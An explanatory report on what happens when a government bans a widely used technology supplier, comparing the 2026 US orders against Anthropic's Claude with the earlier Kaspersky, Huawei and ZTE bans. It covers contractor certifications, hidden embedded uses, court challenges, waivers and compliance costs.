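# When a government blacklists a widely used AI vendor: what happens to agencies, contractors and small firms

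## What a vendor ban is and how an AI service gets into other firms' work

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. He posted the order on his social network, Truth Social, at 3:47 p.m., after a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department (called the Department of War in executive branch documents since September 2025). The department wanted Claude for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to lift its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The same day the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told staff it had blocked Claude "effective immediately", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*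 (2026). At the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, an agency leader said in The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026).

Regardless of who was right in the dispute, these people had work in progress in a tool that an order switched off, and their agencies had to finish that work some other way. Although a government chose the date, the agencies faced a continuity problem much like one caused by a flood or a supplier's bankruptcy.

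A vendor ban, or blacklisting, is a government order that stops some set of people from buying, using or selling one named supplier's products. The United States imposed such bans on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, and on the Chinese telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Italy's data protection authority halted OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in 2023, and several governments have kept the Chinese AI company DeepSeek off official devices. An AI service can be harder to find than an antivirus program, which is installed on the user's computer. Claude, for example, is normally a hosted model, meaning that its developer or a cloud company runs it and customers reach it over a network, often through a third company's product that carries a different name.

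### Whom an order binds

News reports use "ban" for orders that have little in common beyond the supplier's name. It helps to ask who has to obey.

| Who must obey | What the order does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Forbids them to buy or use the product | US directive on Kaspersky, 2017 |
| Officials buying certain systems | Shuts the supplier out of those contracts | Section 3252 finding against Anthropic, March 2026 |
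| Government contractors | Forbids them to use the product, or deal with the supplier, themselves | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's post on Anthropic, 27 February 2026 |
| The supplier, toward all customers | Forbids sale to anyone in the country | US Commerce Department ban on Kaspersky, 2024 |
| The supplier of an online service | Cuts off users in one country | Italian order on ChatGPT, 2023 |

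The 2017 Kaspersky directive (*BOD 17-01*, reproduced by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA) bound federal executive agencies but did not cover national security systems. Private firms with no government work could keep using the software.

Exclusion from certain contracts is narrower still. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. 3252) and Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. 4713). Such a designation is a formal finding that someone could use a supplier's products to subvert government systems. The two statutes define the risk differently and send legal challenges to different courts. The Section 3252 finding legally barred Anthropic from supplying products for national security systems, as a contractor or subcontractor. The California court noted that Section 3252 does not let the Secretary exclude a company from other agencies' work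 or make every defence contractor cut ties with it.

Hegseth's post, a little over an hour after Trump's, went much further, barring anyone doing business with the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under that wording, a company that sold boots to the Army could not have paid for Claude to write its catalogue. The court held the post unlawful in August. Section 889 of a 2018 defence law, which covers Huawei and ZTE equipment, is a more settled example of a rule that applies inside a contractor's own offices.

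A ban on sale legally restricts the seller, not the user. Under the 2024 Kaspersky ban, people who kept the software faced no legal penalty (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*, 2024). But Kaspersky had to stop sending updates on 29 September 2024, and antivirus software is soon of little use without updates on new viruses. Italy's order also applied to the company, limiting OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. The authority offered to lift the limit if OpenAI met certain conditions by 30 April (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023). In both cases, users had to find alternatives even though the orders did not bind them.

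Suppliers can also move between rows of the table. Kaspersky went from the top row to a complete ban on sale in seven years, and Anthropic was in three rows within a week.

### Six ways in

Whether an order affects a given office depends on how the product got there. An AI model can enter an organisation in at least six ways, which leave quite different traces.

- Staff may log in through a direct subscription to the developer's own product. HHS gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025 under a deal that cost each agency $1 a year, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. There is a contract, an invoice and a list of accounts.
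- The firm's own software may call the model through an interface (an API), sending text over the network and receiving an answer. The invoice names the developer, and the call is there in the source code for anyone who knows to look.
- The firm may rent the model from a cloud company's catalogue, such as Amazon's Bedrock. The bill then comes from Amazon, and the model is an item on it alongside storage and servers.
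- The model may power a feature inside software that the firm bought for some other reason. The firm's records show the software company's name and often nothing else.
- A subcontractor may use the model in its own work. Only the subcontractor has the records.
- Finished work may contain what the model produced: code, reports, drawings, proposals. Unless somebody kept a note at the time, there may be no record anywhere.

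Several of these can be combined. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes how the Department of Veterans Affairs reviewed possible cyber incidents with a tool from a security company, Andesite AI. The tool ran a Claude model through Amazon's catalogue, so two companies stood between the department and Anthropic. The department's public inventory of AI uses named Claude, but if the entry had listed only Andesite, a search for Anthropic would not have found it.

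The last item on the list causes the most unusual difficulties, because cancelling a subscription does not remove it. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members had no clear guidance for cases where "Anthropic-assisted work product is embedded into their offerings". A paragraph that Claude drafted last year cannot send data anywhere or refuse an instruction, so removing it would serve no clear security purpose, but a loosely worded contract clause might still cover that paragraph.

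Orders differ in which of these routes they close. *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (D'Emilio and O'Brien, 2023) reported that the move was unlikely to affect companies that already licensed the same technology, such as Microsoft for its Bing search engine. An Italian office could therefore lose the chatbot but still use the model through another product. The 2017 Kaspersky directive likewise excluded Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products. The 2024 ban covered such products because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), users are less likely to know where code came from under "white labeling", where one company sells another's software under its own brand. Covering embedded and rebranded products makes a ban more complete, but it leaves the job of finding them to people who may have no means of doing it.

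### One subcontractor, from order to signature

Suppose a thirty-person company, Tern Software, writes programs that schedule aircraft repairs. A large aerospace firm has a contract with the Navy to maintain aircraft and pays Tern for the scheduling. The aerospace firm is the prime contractor because its contract is with the government. Tern is a subcontractor and may never have spoken to anyone in the Navy.

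Tern uses Claude in three ways and may use it in a fourth. Its twelve programmers have Claude subscriptions, its product calls Claude to summarise mechanics' notes, and Claude drafted some of the code Tern has delivered over the past year. Tern also buys help-desk software from another company. That software includes an AI assistant, and nobody at Tern has asked which model it uses.

Now the government bans the supplier and the Navy adds a clause to the prime contract. The clause is a flow-down, a term the prime contractor must pass on to its subcontractors, so it reaches Tern as an email from the aerospace firm's purchasing office. The email has a certification attached, a formal statement that the signer does not supply or use the banned product. Tern's owner can answer for the subscriptions and the summaries in an afternoon. For the help-desk assistant, the owner has to write to its maker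 and wait. The answer for the old code depends on how the form defines "use". After the Anthropic orders, law firms advised contractors on these points. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) urged contractors to look for Claude inside third-party platforms as well as in their own calls to it, and warned that they might have to disclose or undo its use in proposals, deliverables or software to avoid an inaccurate certification.

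The order allows a phase-out period, say six months, before use must end. Tern will probably have less time. The aerospace firm must collect answers from all its suppliers before it can sign its own certification, so it asks for Tern's within sixty days. Rebuilding the summaries will take longer than that. Tern can hope for a waiver, which is official permission to keep using the product for a limited time or a particular purpose, but only the government can grant one, and Tern has to persuade the aerospace firm to ask for it.

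Tern also sells its scheduler to commercial airlines, which the ban does not cover, and it could keep Claude in that version. But maintaining two versions is expensive for a firm of thirty people, and the owner is not sure the form allows it, so Tern removes Claude everywhere. This is over-compliance, which means dropping a banned supplier from work the ban does not reach because the limits are unclear or a mistake would have serious consequences. The owner's caution is reasonable. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told The Hill that if a subcontractor disclosed using Anthropic, agencies "would have to terminate that subcontract" and find another firm. Tern may therefore lose the job if it reports using Claude, and a wrong answer on the form may be a false statement to the government.

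### Notice, scope, visibility, substitutes

The disruption a ban causes depends largely on how much notice people get, how clear its scope is, whether they can see the product in their own systems, and whether a substitute is available. The bans on Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Anthropic differ widely on these factors, which makes the factors a fair basis for comparing the cases.

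Bans differ in how much notice they give. The 2017 Kaspersky directive gave agencies thirty days to find the software, sixty to write a plan and ninety to begin removing it. The Commerce Department announced its own Kaspersky ban on 20 June 2024. Kaspersky could make no new agreements with US customers from 20 July and send no updates from 29 September, so existing users had a little over three months. Thompson Hine's *BIS Prohibition on Kaspersky Products* (2024) highlighted both dates for businesses. Trump's post allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War" that were already using Anthropic's products, but staff at the personnel office did not benefit from it. A phase-out sets only the last permitted day of use, and anyone in the chain may stop sooner.

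"Phasing out of it would have been annoying," the HHS leader told The Hill, but with an immediate shutdown "everybody's work was lost". Accounts of the details conflict. FedScoop reported that the first email to HHS staff promised to preserve user history, and NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* reported that the message ending log-ins went out the following Monday. Some of the work may have been inaccessible rather than destroyed, but that would have made little difference to staff with deadlines that week. A sudden cutoff doesn't always do lasting damage. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that after Italy's order, Italian programmers' software releases fell by about half for two business days and then recovered.

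The Anthropic orders' worst flaw was their unclear scope. Nearly three weeks after Trump's post, The Hill found agencies that had received no formal guidance beyond the post, and civilian AI leaders who did not know whether it covered contractors that used Claude internally but not in their work for agencies. Agencies also interpreted the same words differently. NASA planned to meet a six-month deadline, while the Treasury stopped using Anthropic's products at once. Hegseth's post covered all commerce with Anthropic, his department's designation letter covered national security systems, and Anthropic maintained that the designation could apply only to work on Defense Department contracts.

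Court rulings have since reduced the doubt but not removed it. In August 2026 the California judge ruled the Section 3252 designation unlawful. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one, so the Defense Department can go on removing Claude and barring it from the department's work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). CCIA, a technology trade association, argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain than before, because the majority read the statute as requiring no hostile intent (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). The association speaks for vendors, so it has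 an interest in a narrow reading of the statute. But its practical worry is sound, because a contractor can check whether a supplier has ties to a foreign adversary but can hardly predict which supplier's licence terms an official will regard as a danger.

People can use the notice period to replace a banned AI tool only once they have found where they use it. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of twenty agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it called almost certainly an undercount. The inventories leave out the Defense Department and most research uses, and some entries may list only the cloud or software company that sold the tool. Claude did not appear on the Treasury's list, although about 100 of the department's engineers were using Anthropic's products to write code. A thirty-person firm with no inventory will probably miss more than the Treasury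 did.

The Treasury's engineers are also the best example of why a ready substitute matters. A spokesman told FedScoop that they had moved without trouble to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The department was carrying out the president's order and had reason to play down any difficulty, but the account is plausible because a programmer can switch coding assistants in an afternoon. Thousands of State Department staff used an internal chatbot, StateChat, for summaries, drafting and translation. It already ran on several models, so officials could remove Claude and keep the rest. HHS staff still had ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. NASA had two chatbots, one in a pilot and one still in planning, that listed only a Claude model, and it was unclear whether either had a fallback.

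Military work was harder to judge, and officials contradicted each other about it. In mid-February, before the ban, one conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult, because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Nine days later Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that his department had many other vendors. The anonymous official is more credible, because the official was admitting a weakness while Hegseth was pressing for a concession. Vetting was another difficulty, since Anthropic had gone through eighteen months of it before the Defense Department cleared it to support classified projects. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the ban, Taft noted, but the department would still have to connect the new model, test it on the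 tasks the old one did, and find out where it fails.

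## Kaspersky: removing software from US agencies and then from the market

The US government acted against Kaspersky in two stages, seven years apart. It first removed the company's software from its own computers, then barred the company from selling to anyone in the country. Federal agencies had fair warning of the ban and good substitutes for the software, but they had trouble finding where it was installed.

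Kaspersky had about 400 million users worldwide in 2017. An antivirus program has to read almost every file on a computer and can delete what it finds, so whoever controls it has a great deal of power over the machine. Jeanette Manfra, then the assistant secretary for cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress why she distrusted Kaspersky's software in testimony printed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity* (2018). She said that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, that Russian law let the intelligence services demand the company's help and intercept traffic crossing Russian networks, and that attackers could exploit the software's deep access to its users' files.

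### Ninety days to begin

The General Services Administration, which runs contracts that other agencies buy from, dropped Kaspersky from its approved vendors on 11 July 2017, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017). Copies already installed stayed in place. On 13 September, Homeland Security directed civilian agencies to start removing the software after ninety days.

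The directive, as published on CISA's website, required each agency's plan to list the affected machines and their purposes, its contracts with Kaspersky, the security functions it would lose by removing the software, the proposed replacement and the cost. After day ninety, the agency had to report progress every thirty days until it finished, but the directive set no deadline for finishing.

The directive covered any system that a contractor ran on an agency's behalf, but each agency decided which systems those were, and Manfra could not say that Homeland Security knew of every one. On 28 September the Defense Department, whose own systems fell largely outside the directive, told contractors to remove Kaspersky products immediately from their classified systems under its supervision.

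### How agencies looked, and what they found

NASA's search is the best documented. Its networks had more than 160,000 components. Scanning tools listed the software on each connected machine. Security staff watched network traffic for anything communicating with Kaspersky, since an antivirus program regularly contacts its maker for updates. Procurement staff searched contract databases and purchase-card records, and NASA also questioned the people responsible for particular systems. Homeland Security separately checked network traffic for agency machines that contacted Kaspersky's addresses.

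NASA's purchase records did not help it find Kaspersky software. They showed no purchase of the software as a separate product, yet between January 2013 and August 2017 staff found it on a small number of machines. Renee Wynn, NASA's chief information officer, thought most copies had come free with larger hardware purchases. Some were on devices that belonged to international partners or staff. NASA removed copies as it found them, and on 13 October 2017 it reported that it had none.

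NASA had given much the same answer before. In November 2013 the committee's staff asked whether it used Kaspersky products. NASA asked its research centres, searched its purchase records, and found none. It found copies later, when it got better scanning tools. Some may have been added after 2013, but NASA attributed the difference to the tools.

By the hearing on 14 November 2017, 96 of 102 agencies had reported to Homeland Security. The other six were very small, some with only six to ten staff, and lacked the tools to search. Manfra testified that about 15% of the agencies that reported had found Kaspersky products. Later that day, a department official told Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, that it was 13%. Both figures amount to a dozen or so agencies. Manfra believed that in most cases the software had come bundled with something else.

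That low share is partly the result of years of quiet removal. Manfra had known of concerns about Kaspersky since 2014, and agencies that received classified briefings, including Homeland Security, had been taking the software off their systems. The Defense Department had decided against using it because of intelligence reports and had licences for two rival products, McAfee and Symantec. The directive was aimed mainly at civilian agencies that could not base purchasing decisions on classified information. Agencies would have had far more software to remove if the order had been a surprise and the product had been in good standing.

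### Code inside other companies' products

Kaspersky's installed programs were easier to remove than its code inside other companies' products. Kaspersky sold development kits that let other manufacturers build its virus-scanning code into their own hardware and software. In questions sent to witnesses after the hearing, the committee named Cisco, Juniper and Microsoft as companies whose products reportedly contained such code, and noted that product information did not always disclose it.

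Kaspersky code built into another company's network firewall is harder to find than an installed Kaspersky program, which appears under its own name in a machine's list of software. The built-in code appears under the firewall maker's name, if at all. The firewall may not allow an outside scanner to run on it, and a traffic check for Kaspersky's addresses could also miss the code because its updates may come from the firewall maker's servers. The remaining option is to ask the manufacturer, which may have to ask its own suppliers.

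The directive avoided the problem by excluding embedded code. Members of Congress were unhappy about this, and Manfra told them that her department was still working out how to find such code. In later written answers, NASA was confident that its scans covered embedded components and had found no active ones. A scan can detect only what it has been set up to look for, so that answer deserves less weight than NASA's count of installed programs. The Defense Department was still gathering the information and had not asked its contractors for any. Homeland Security declined to say what contractors had found because Kaspersky had by then sued.

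Troy Newman, president of the security company Cyber5, argued in a written statement that uninstalling Kaspersky's software could leave parts of it behind, and that the safest course was to uninstall it and then replace the hard drive. He thought this might be cheaper than a thorough clean-up. Asked about the idea, Wynn would not endorse replacing every drive and said the answer depended on the machine.

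### Ten months, and a cost nobody added up

Homeland Security closed the directive in July 2018, ten months after issuing it, according to *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Closure does not prove that agencies had removed every copy of the software. Under its draft procedures, the department could close a directive either because all agencies had complied or because Congress had written the requirement into law, which Congress had done by then. GAO also found that the department independently checked what agencies reported for only some of its directives.

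The cost is harder to establish because Homeland Security does not appear to have published a total. Each agency had to include licence, maintenance and replacement costs in its plan. The directive said there might be "budgetary implications" but provided no money. For most agencies the bill was probably small, since they had found no Kaspersky software and already paid for another antivirus product. The larger cost was probably the staff time spent searching, including at the roughly 85% of agencies that had nothing to remove.

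### Congress widens the ban and contracts carry it outward

The President signed the defence act for fiscal 2018 in mid-December 2017, days after Homeland Security made its directive final. Section 1634 of the act barred every part of the federal government from using Kaspersky products from 1 October 2018. The ban covers anything Kaspersky developed or provided "in whole or in part" (Tatel, 2018, *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*). Unlike the directive, it applied to national security systems and embedded code. Congress gave agencies more than nine months to comply, but they now had to search for the embedded code, which Homeland Security had put off.

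In July 2018, agencies began applying the statute to contractors by adding a standard clause, 52.204-23 in the federal procurement rules, to their contracts. The clause forbids contractors to supply the government with Kaspersky products or anything that has Kaspersky components, or to use them in producing work for the government under the contract. A contractor who discovers a banned item in something already supplied has one business day to report it and ten to explain what it is doing about it. Contractors must also include the clause in all their subcontracts.

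For a firm like Tern Software, the thirty-person subcontractor imagined earlier, this clause would have been fairly mild. It covered what Tern delivered and the computers used to produce it, but not other machines such as the receptionist's laptop. Tern had to report any Kaspersky products it found, but it did not have to sign a statement in advance that it had none, as the later rules would require for Huawei and ZTE equipment. The clause was weak in that a firm that never looked was unlikely to find anything, although a small firm's computers are much easier to search for an antivirus program than an agency's 160,000 components.

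### Kaspersky in court

Kaspersky sued twice. In the first suit, filed in December 2017, it challenged the directive under administrative law and the constitutional right to due process, but it did not challenge the statute. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. et al v. Department of Homeland Security et al* (2018), the company filed the second suit only after this omission had become a problem for the first. In the second suit, it argued that Section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The district court dismissed both suits, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissals on 30 November 2018.

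The government conceded that the statute singled out Kaspersky, so the court had to decide whether the statute was a punishment. Judge David Tatel, writing for the court, weighed the burden on the company against the purpose of the law. He found that protecting federal computers was a genuine purpose and that experts had warned Congress about Kaspersky in particular. Kaspersky suggested less severe measures, such as an expiry date or the ordinary procedure for excluding a firm from future contracts. Tatel answered that the ordinary procedure would also have ended Kaspersky's government business, but would have left its software on federal machines. He distinguished the statute from historical bills of attainder, which had branded people as disloyal, and compared it to a customer taking its business elsewhere.

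The suit against the directive then failed almost automatically. The statute banned everything the directive banned and more, so striking down the directive would not have helped Kaspersky. A company that Congress has named in a statute therefore has less to gain from suing than one like Anthropic, which was fighting findings that officials had made under general laws.

Kaspersky's main reply to the security allegations was that nobody had proved them. Manfra had told the subcommittee that the government had no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky products had led to a breach of its systems. Kaspersky Lab repeated this in a court filing and added that the department had admitted it in its final decision. The company also complained that Manfra had refused to judge press reports at the hearing, after relying on them in the memoranda that justified the ban. The most damaging report, in The New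 York Times, was that Russian hackers had used the software to steal classified files from a National Security Agency worker's home computer.

Kaspersky also offered its source code for inspection. Manfra replied that this would not be enough, and she was right about that, because an inspection covers only the current code and antivirus software changes with every update. Kaspersky could fairly object that nobody had shown wrongdoing, but the government's case had never depended on that, and the court did not require proof of a breach. In Tatel's view, Congress could act on a likely threat without waiting for the harm.

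### 2024: the ban on sales and updates

Tatel had stressed that everyone outside the government was still free to buy Kaspersky's products. In June 2024 the Commerce Department ended that freedom by banning new US sales from 20 July. Its order was the first of its kind under a 2019 presidential order on technology supply chains, according to International Trade Insights, a trade-law blog. Kaspersky announced that it would start closing its US operations on 20 July because the business was no longer viable.

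Kaspersky arranged to pass its existing customers, roughly a million people by press accounts, to Pango, an American company with an antivirus product called UltraAV. Customers got emails in early September saying UltraAV would take over their protection. Around 19 September, Windows users found that Kaspersky's software had deleted itself and that UltraAV was running in its place. Some also found a second unfamiliar program, UltraVPN.

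Many customers complained angrily on Reddit and on Kaspersky's own forum. Some had mistaken the new program for a virus, and others said it came back after they uninstalled it. The emails had announced a change of supplier but had not made clear that the new software would install itself. Kaspersky said the automatic switch spared customers a gap in protection when the company left the market. Pango pointed to the emails, which could have reached only customers with a valid address on file.

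The explanation is partly convincing. Many people would have ignored a request to install something new and kept using an antivirus program that no longer received updates for new viruses. After 29 September, Kaspersky also could not legally have sent the update that made the switch. But it could have asked users on screen first. Although the episode did no harm, it showed what had worried the government in 2017. Kaspersky had remotely removed one program from its users' computers and installed another with the same deep access, and many users learned of it afterwards.

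### How far the comparison with AI goes

Other companies build both AI models and antivirus software into products under their own names, and both depend on their supplier after the sale. These similarities matter for a ban. A hosted model is the more dependent of the two. Kaspersky's software would have kept working for a while after its last update, getting gradually worse, whereas a hosted model stops as soon as the supplier or the cloud company closes the account.

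Two of NASA's four search methods would also miss a hosted AI model built into another company's product. A scanner would find no program, and a traffic check would show only the other company's servers. That leaves purchase records and asking people, the two methods NASA used in 2013 to conclude that it had no Kaspersky software.

Antivirus programs are easy to replace because they do much the same job for every customer, and customers build nothing on top of them. Pango could therefore swap one for another on a very large number of computers within days, and the complaints were mostly about consent rather than lost work. A firm that has spent a year fitting its instructions, checks and staff habits to one AI model could not switch as quickly, because it would first have to test the new model on its own tasks.

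## Huawei and ZTE: contractor certifications and network replacement

On 13 August 2018, weeks after agencies began adding the Kaspersky clause to contracts, the President signed a defence act for fiscal 2019. Section 889 applied to the rest of a contractor's business as well as its government work. It mainly targeted network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but it also covered radios and cameras from three other Chinese companies, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, when used for purposes such as public safety, guarding government buildings or monitoring critical infrastructure. Congress later set up a separate programme to pay small telephone companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their networks.

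### Banning sale and banning use

Part A of Section 889, in force since 13 August 2019, bars agencies from buying the listed equipment, or any system or service that depends on it. Part B, in force since 13 August 2020, bars agencies from signing, extending or renewing a contract with a company that uses the equipment, even in work unrelated to the government.

Part A hardly affects a caterer that supplies meals to an Army base, because meals contain no network equipment. But if the caterer's head office uses a Huawei router to run its network, Part B stops the Army from renewing the contract.

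Part B formally lets the caterer keep the router if it gives up the Army's business. The interim rule that put Part B into effect, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), lists removing the equipment as optional. A firm that earns 2% of its revenue from the government can realistically choose either option, but for one that earns most of its revenue that way, Part B is effectively a ban on using the equipment.

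To comply with a ban on sale, a firm has to know what is in its products, and it usually has parts lists and supplier contracts for that. A ban on use requires it to know about every camera, router and telephone system it relies on, including some that a landlord or an internet provider chose. Under a ban on sale, the firm can also keep the banned supplier in products for other customers. Part B, the ban on use, does not allow this because it applies to the whole company.

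### What counts as use, and how hard to look

Part B applies when a firm uses the equipment as a "substantial or essential component" of a system, or as "critical technology" in one. The procurement rules treat a component as substantial or essential if the system cannot work properly without it. A Huawei router that connects an office to the internet would therefore count, but a broken router kept in storage would not.

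The law has two exceptions. The first covers equipment that can neither route nor read users' data. The second lets agencies buy services that connect to another company's facilities, such as phone roaming or backhaul, the links between local masts and the main network. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, which write the federal procurement rules, read the second exception as protecting only the government's own purchases. It therefore doesn't protect a contractor whose internet connection runs over Huawei backhaul, even though the contractor may not know whose equipment is in the link.

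The rule is workable because it requires only a limited search. Before answering, a firm must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means looking through information it already has, mainly documents and records, to find out who made or provided its equipment. It does not need an internal or outside audit. If the search turns up nothing, the firm may state that it does not use the banned equipment.

This standard is lenient on small firms, but it will miss some banned products. NASA's 2013 search for Kaspersky software would probably have met it, and that search found nothing. A 2026 proposal would nevertheless apply the standard to all the supplier bans in the procurement rules and allow 72 hours for reports, according to LexBlog's *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026). The proposal covers exclusions under the 2018 law that created Section 4713, one of the two statutes used against Anthropic.

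Every subcontractor is bound by Part A's ban on supplying the equipment, but not by Part B's ban on using it. Part B applies only to companies with which an agency "enters into a contract", and agencies don't sign contracts with subcontractors. Tern Software, the thirty-person firm imagined earlier, could legally keep a ZTE router in its office as long as it was only a subcontractor. Its customer might still ask about the router. Under the rule, prime contractors must look at any supplier whose covered equipment or services they use themselves, and a cautious purchasing office may find it easier to ask every supplier.

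### Tern bids for a contract of its own

If Tern now bid for a small job directly with the Coast Guard, it would be a prime contractor, so Part B would apply. The rule covers even the smallest purchases, and it covers ordinary off-the-shelf goods.

Tern registers in the government's contractor database, where it must state at least once a year whether it provides the listed equipment to the government and whether it uses any itself. The owner checks the database's list of excluded companies and then the firm's invoices. The router and telephones are fine, but a 2017 invoice shows a Dahua camera over the back door. The law covers Dahua cameras only for purposes connected with security or public safety, which probably doesn't include the back door of a software company. But a new camera costs only a couple of hundred dollars and a mistake could put a federal contract at risk, so the owner sensibly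 over-complies by replacing the camera, then ticks "does not".

If the owner had ticked "does", Tern would have had to complete a longer form with every offer, listing the equipment's maker, brand and model number and explaining how the firm uses it.

Two months after Tern wins the job, a programmer notices that the box Tern's internet provider installed is a ZTE product with the provider's logo on it. Tern must report this twice, with the same deadlines as in the Kaspersky clause. The first report, to the contracting officer, must give the contract number, the supplier, the brand, the model and whatever Tern already knows about fixing the problem. The second must describe what Tern had done to keep such equipment out and what more it will do.

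The government mostly takes Tern's word for all this, and a contracting officer may rely on a "does not" answer unless there is reason to question it. But an inaccurate answer is a breach of contract, which can lead to termination and financial penalties. At public meetings before the rule came out, contractors also worried about the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money from firms that make false claims for payment.

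The three agencies estimated that the paperwork would take a firm like Tern 41 hours: 28 to read the two clauses, four to train staff, eight to read about the yearly form and one to fill it in. At the agencies' rate of $94.76 an hour, that comes to about $3,900, not including the search through the invoices or the new camera.

### Waivers

Until 13 August 2022, the head of an agency could waive Part B once for a particular contractor. The contractor had to justify the extra time, list all the covered equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan for phasing it out. The agency had to consult the office of the Director of National Intelligence, give notice fifteen days before granting the waiver, and inform Congress within thirty days of granting it. The agencies expected this to take at least a few weeks, and said that an agency in a hurry could reasonably give the work to a bidder that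 needed no waiver.

In practice, a small firm with ordinary competitors had little hope of getting a waiver. The only waiver still available comes from the Director of National Intelligence. It has no expiry date but requires a finding that it serves national security. The law therefore gave contractors a transition period that smaller firms had little chance of using.

Nobody knew how many firms would request waivers. The *Supporting Statement for Information Collection*, which the agencies prepared in late 2020, assumed 20,000 a year, each taking the firm 160 hours and the government 320. It acknowledged that there was "no data" behind these estimates.

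### Twelve billion dollars of forms

The July 2020 rule estimated that Part B would cost contractors at least $12 billion in the first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. It estimated the government's costs at $11 billion and $2.2 billion over the same periods.

Almost all of the estimated cost to firms comes from time spent on forms. The government was making about 38.9 million awards a year to 102,792 firms, an average of 378 each. The agencies assumed that each award would require a form that took three hours to complete, at $94.76 an hour, for a total of $11 billion. Reading the rule added $813 million and training added $147 million. The agencies calculated the government's own cost in almost the same way, assuming that an official would spend three hours on each form.

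These assumptions are hard to believe. They imply that the average contractor spends 1,134 hours a year, more than half of one person's working time, answering the same question 378 times. Answers after the first surely take less than the assumed three hours. The lower figure for later years is also poorly supported, because the agencies assumed that only new contractors would fill in the form in those years, although their rule required it with every offer.

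The total also leaves out what may be the largest costs. The agencies had no reliable data on what firms would spend searching for the equipment and could not estimate the cost of replacing it.

About 75,000 small firms won contracts, making up 73% of the companies that did. The agencies accepted that some lacked the resources to update their supply chains and computer systems efficiently. They also expected so many contractors to hire consultants that small businesses might struggle to afford them. But they decided they could not exempt small firms or give them a different timetable.

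A second *Federal Acquisition Regulation* rule in the Federal Register (2020), dated 27 August, eased the burden on contractors by creating a yearly statement. A firm that answers "does not" in it can skip the form that goes with each offer. The agencies estimated that this would save contractors a net $1.6 billion in the first year, although subtracting their own figures gives nearly $1.9 billion. They assumed that only a fifth of firms would benefit at first.

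Later paperwork estimates were far lower. A September 2023 Federal Register notice gave 1.84 million hours a year for all of Section 889, including Part A, and a May 2026 notice gave almost the same figure.

| Date of estimate | What the agencies counted | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | A Part B form with every award | 116.6 million |
| Late 2020 | The same forms, less a fifth | 93.3 million |
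| September 2023 | All Section 889 paperwork, 902,777 firms | 1.84 million |
| May 2026 | All Section 889 paperwork, 987,978 firms | 1.84 million |

At the 2020 hourly rate, the latest figure comes to about $175 million a year, less than 2% of the original estimate for the forms. The newer estimates are based on barely more than one response per firm per year, so officials must have stopped assuming a separate form for every award. The drop probably doesn't mean that firms became fifty times quicker at completing the forms.

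All these figures are estimates. The notices do not report how long firms actually took, how many found covered equipment or what they spent on replacing it. Four people or organisations commented on the paperwork in 2020, none of them on the hours, and nobody commented in 2023. In June 2026 the agencies published a lower estimate, 213,987 hours from 19,894 respondents, for proposed rules that would merge the Section 889 paperwork with that for other supplier bans. The Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026) does not explain the drop. The $12 billion figure for what a ban on use costs American business is therefore a guess, and the agencies have since abandoned it.

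### The case for reaching into contractors' offices

The agencies based their security case on China's record of industrial espionage and on Chinese law, which obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Contractors keep government information on their own networks, so compromised equipment there could leak it even if the government's networks were free of it. The agencies also argued that, without Part B, a contractor choosing a router has little reason to think about national security. They did not put a dollar value on Part B's benefits.

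This argument is good for firms that hold sensitive data but weak for the caterer. The agencies replied that the risk is no smaller when the purchase is small or the product is an ordinary commercial one. That is true when the seller holds sensitive files, but the caterer's network holds menus and staff rotas. A better defence of the blanket rule is that officials would struggle to sort a hundred thousand contractors by the sensitivity of their networks. Even so, a rule limited to networks that handle government information might have kept most of the benefit at much less cost.

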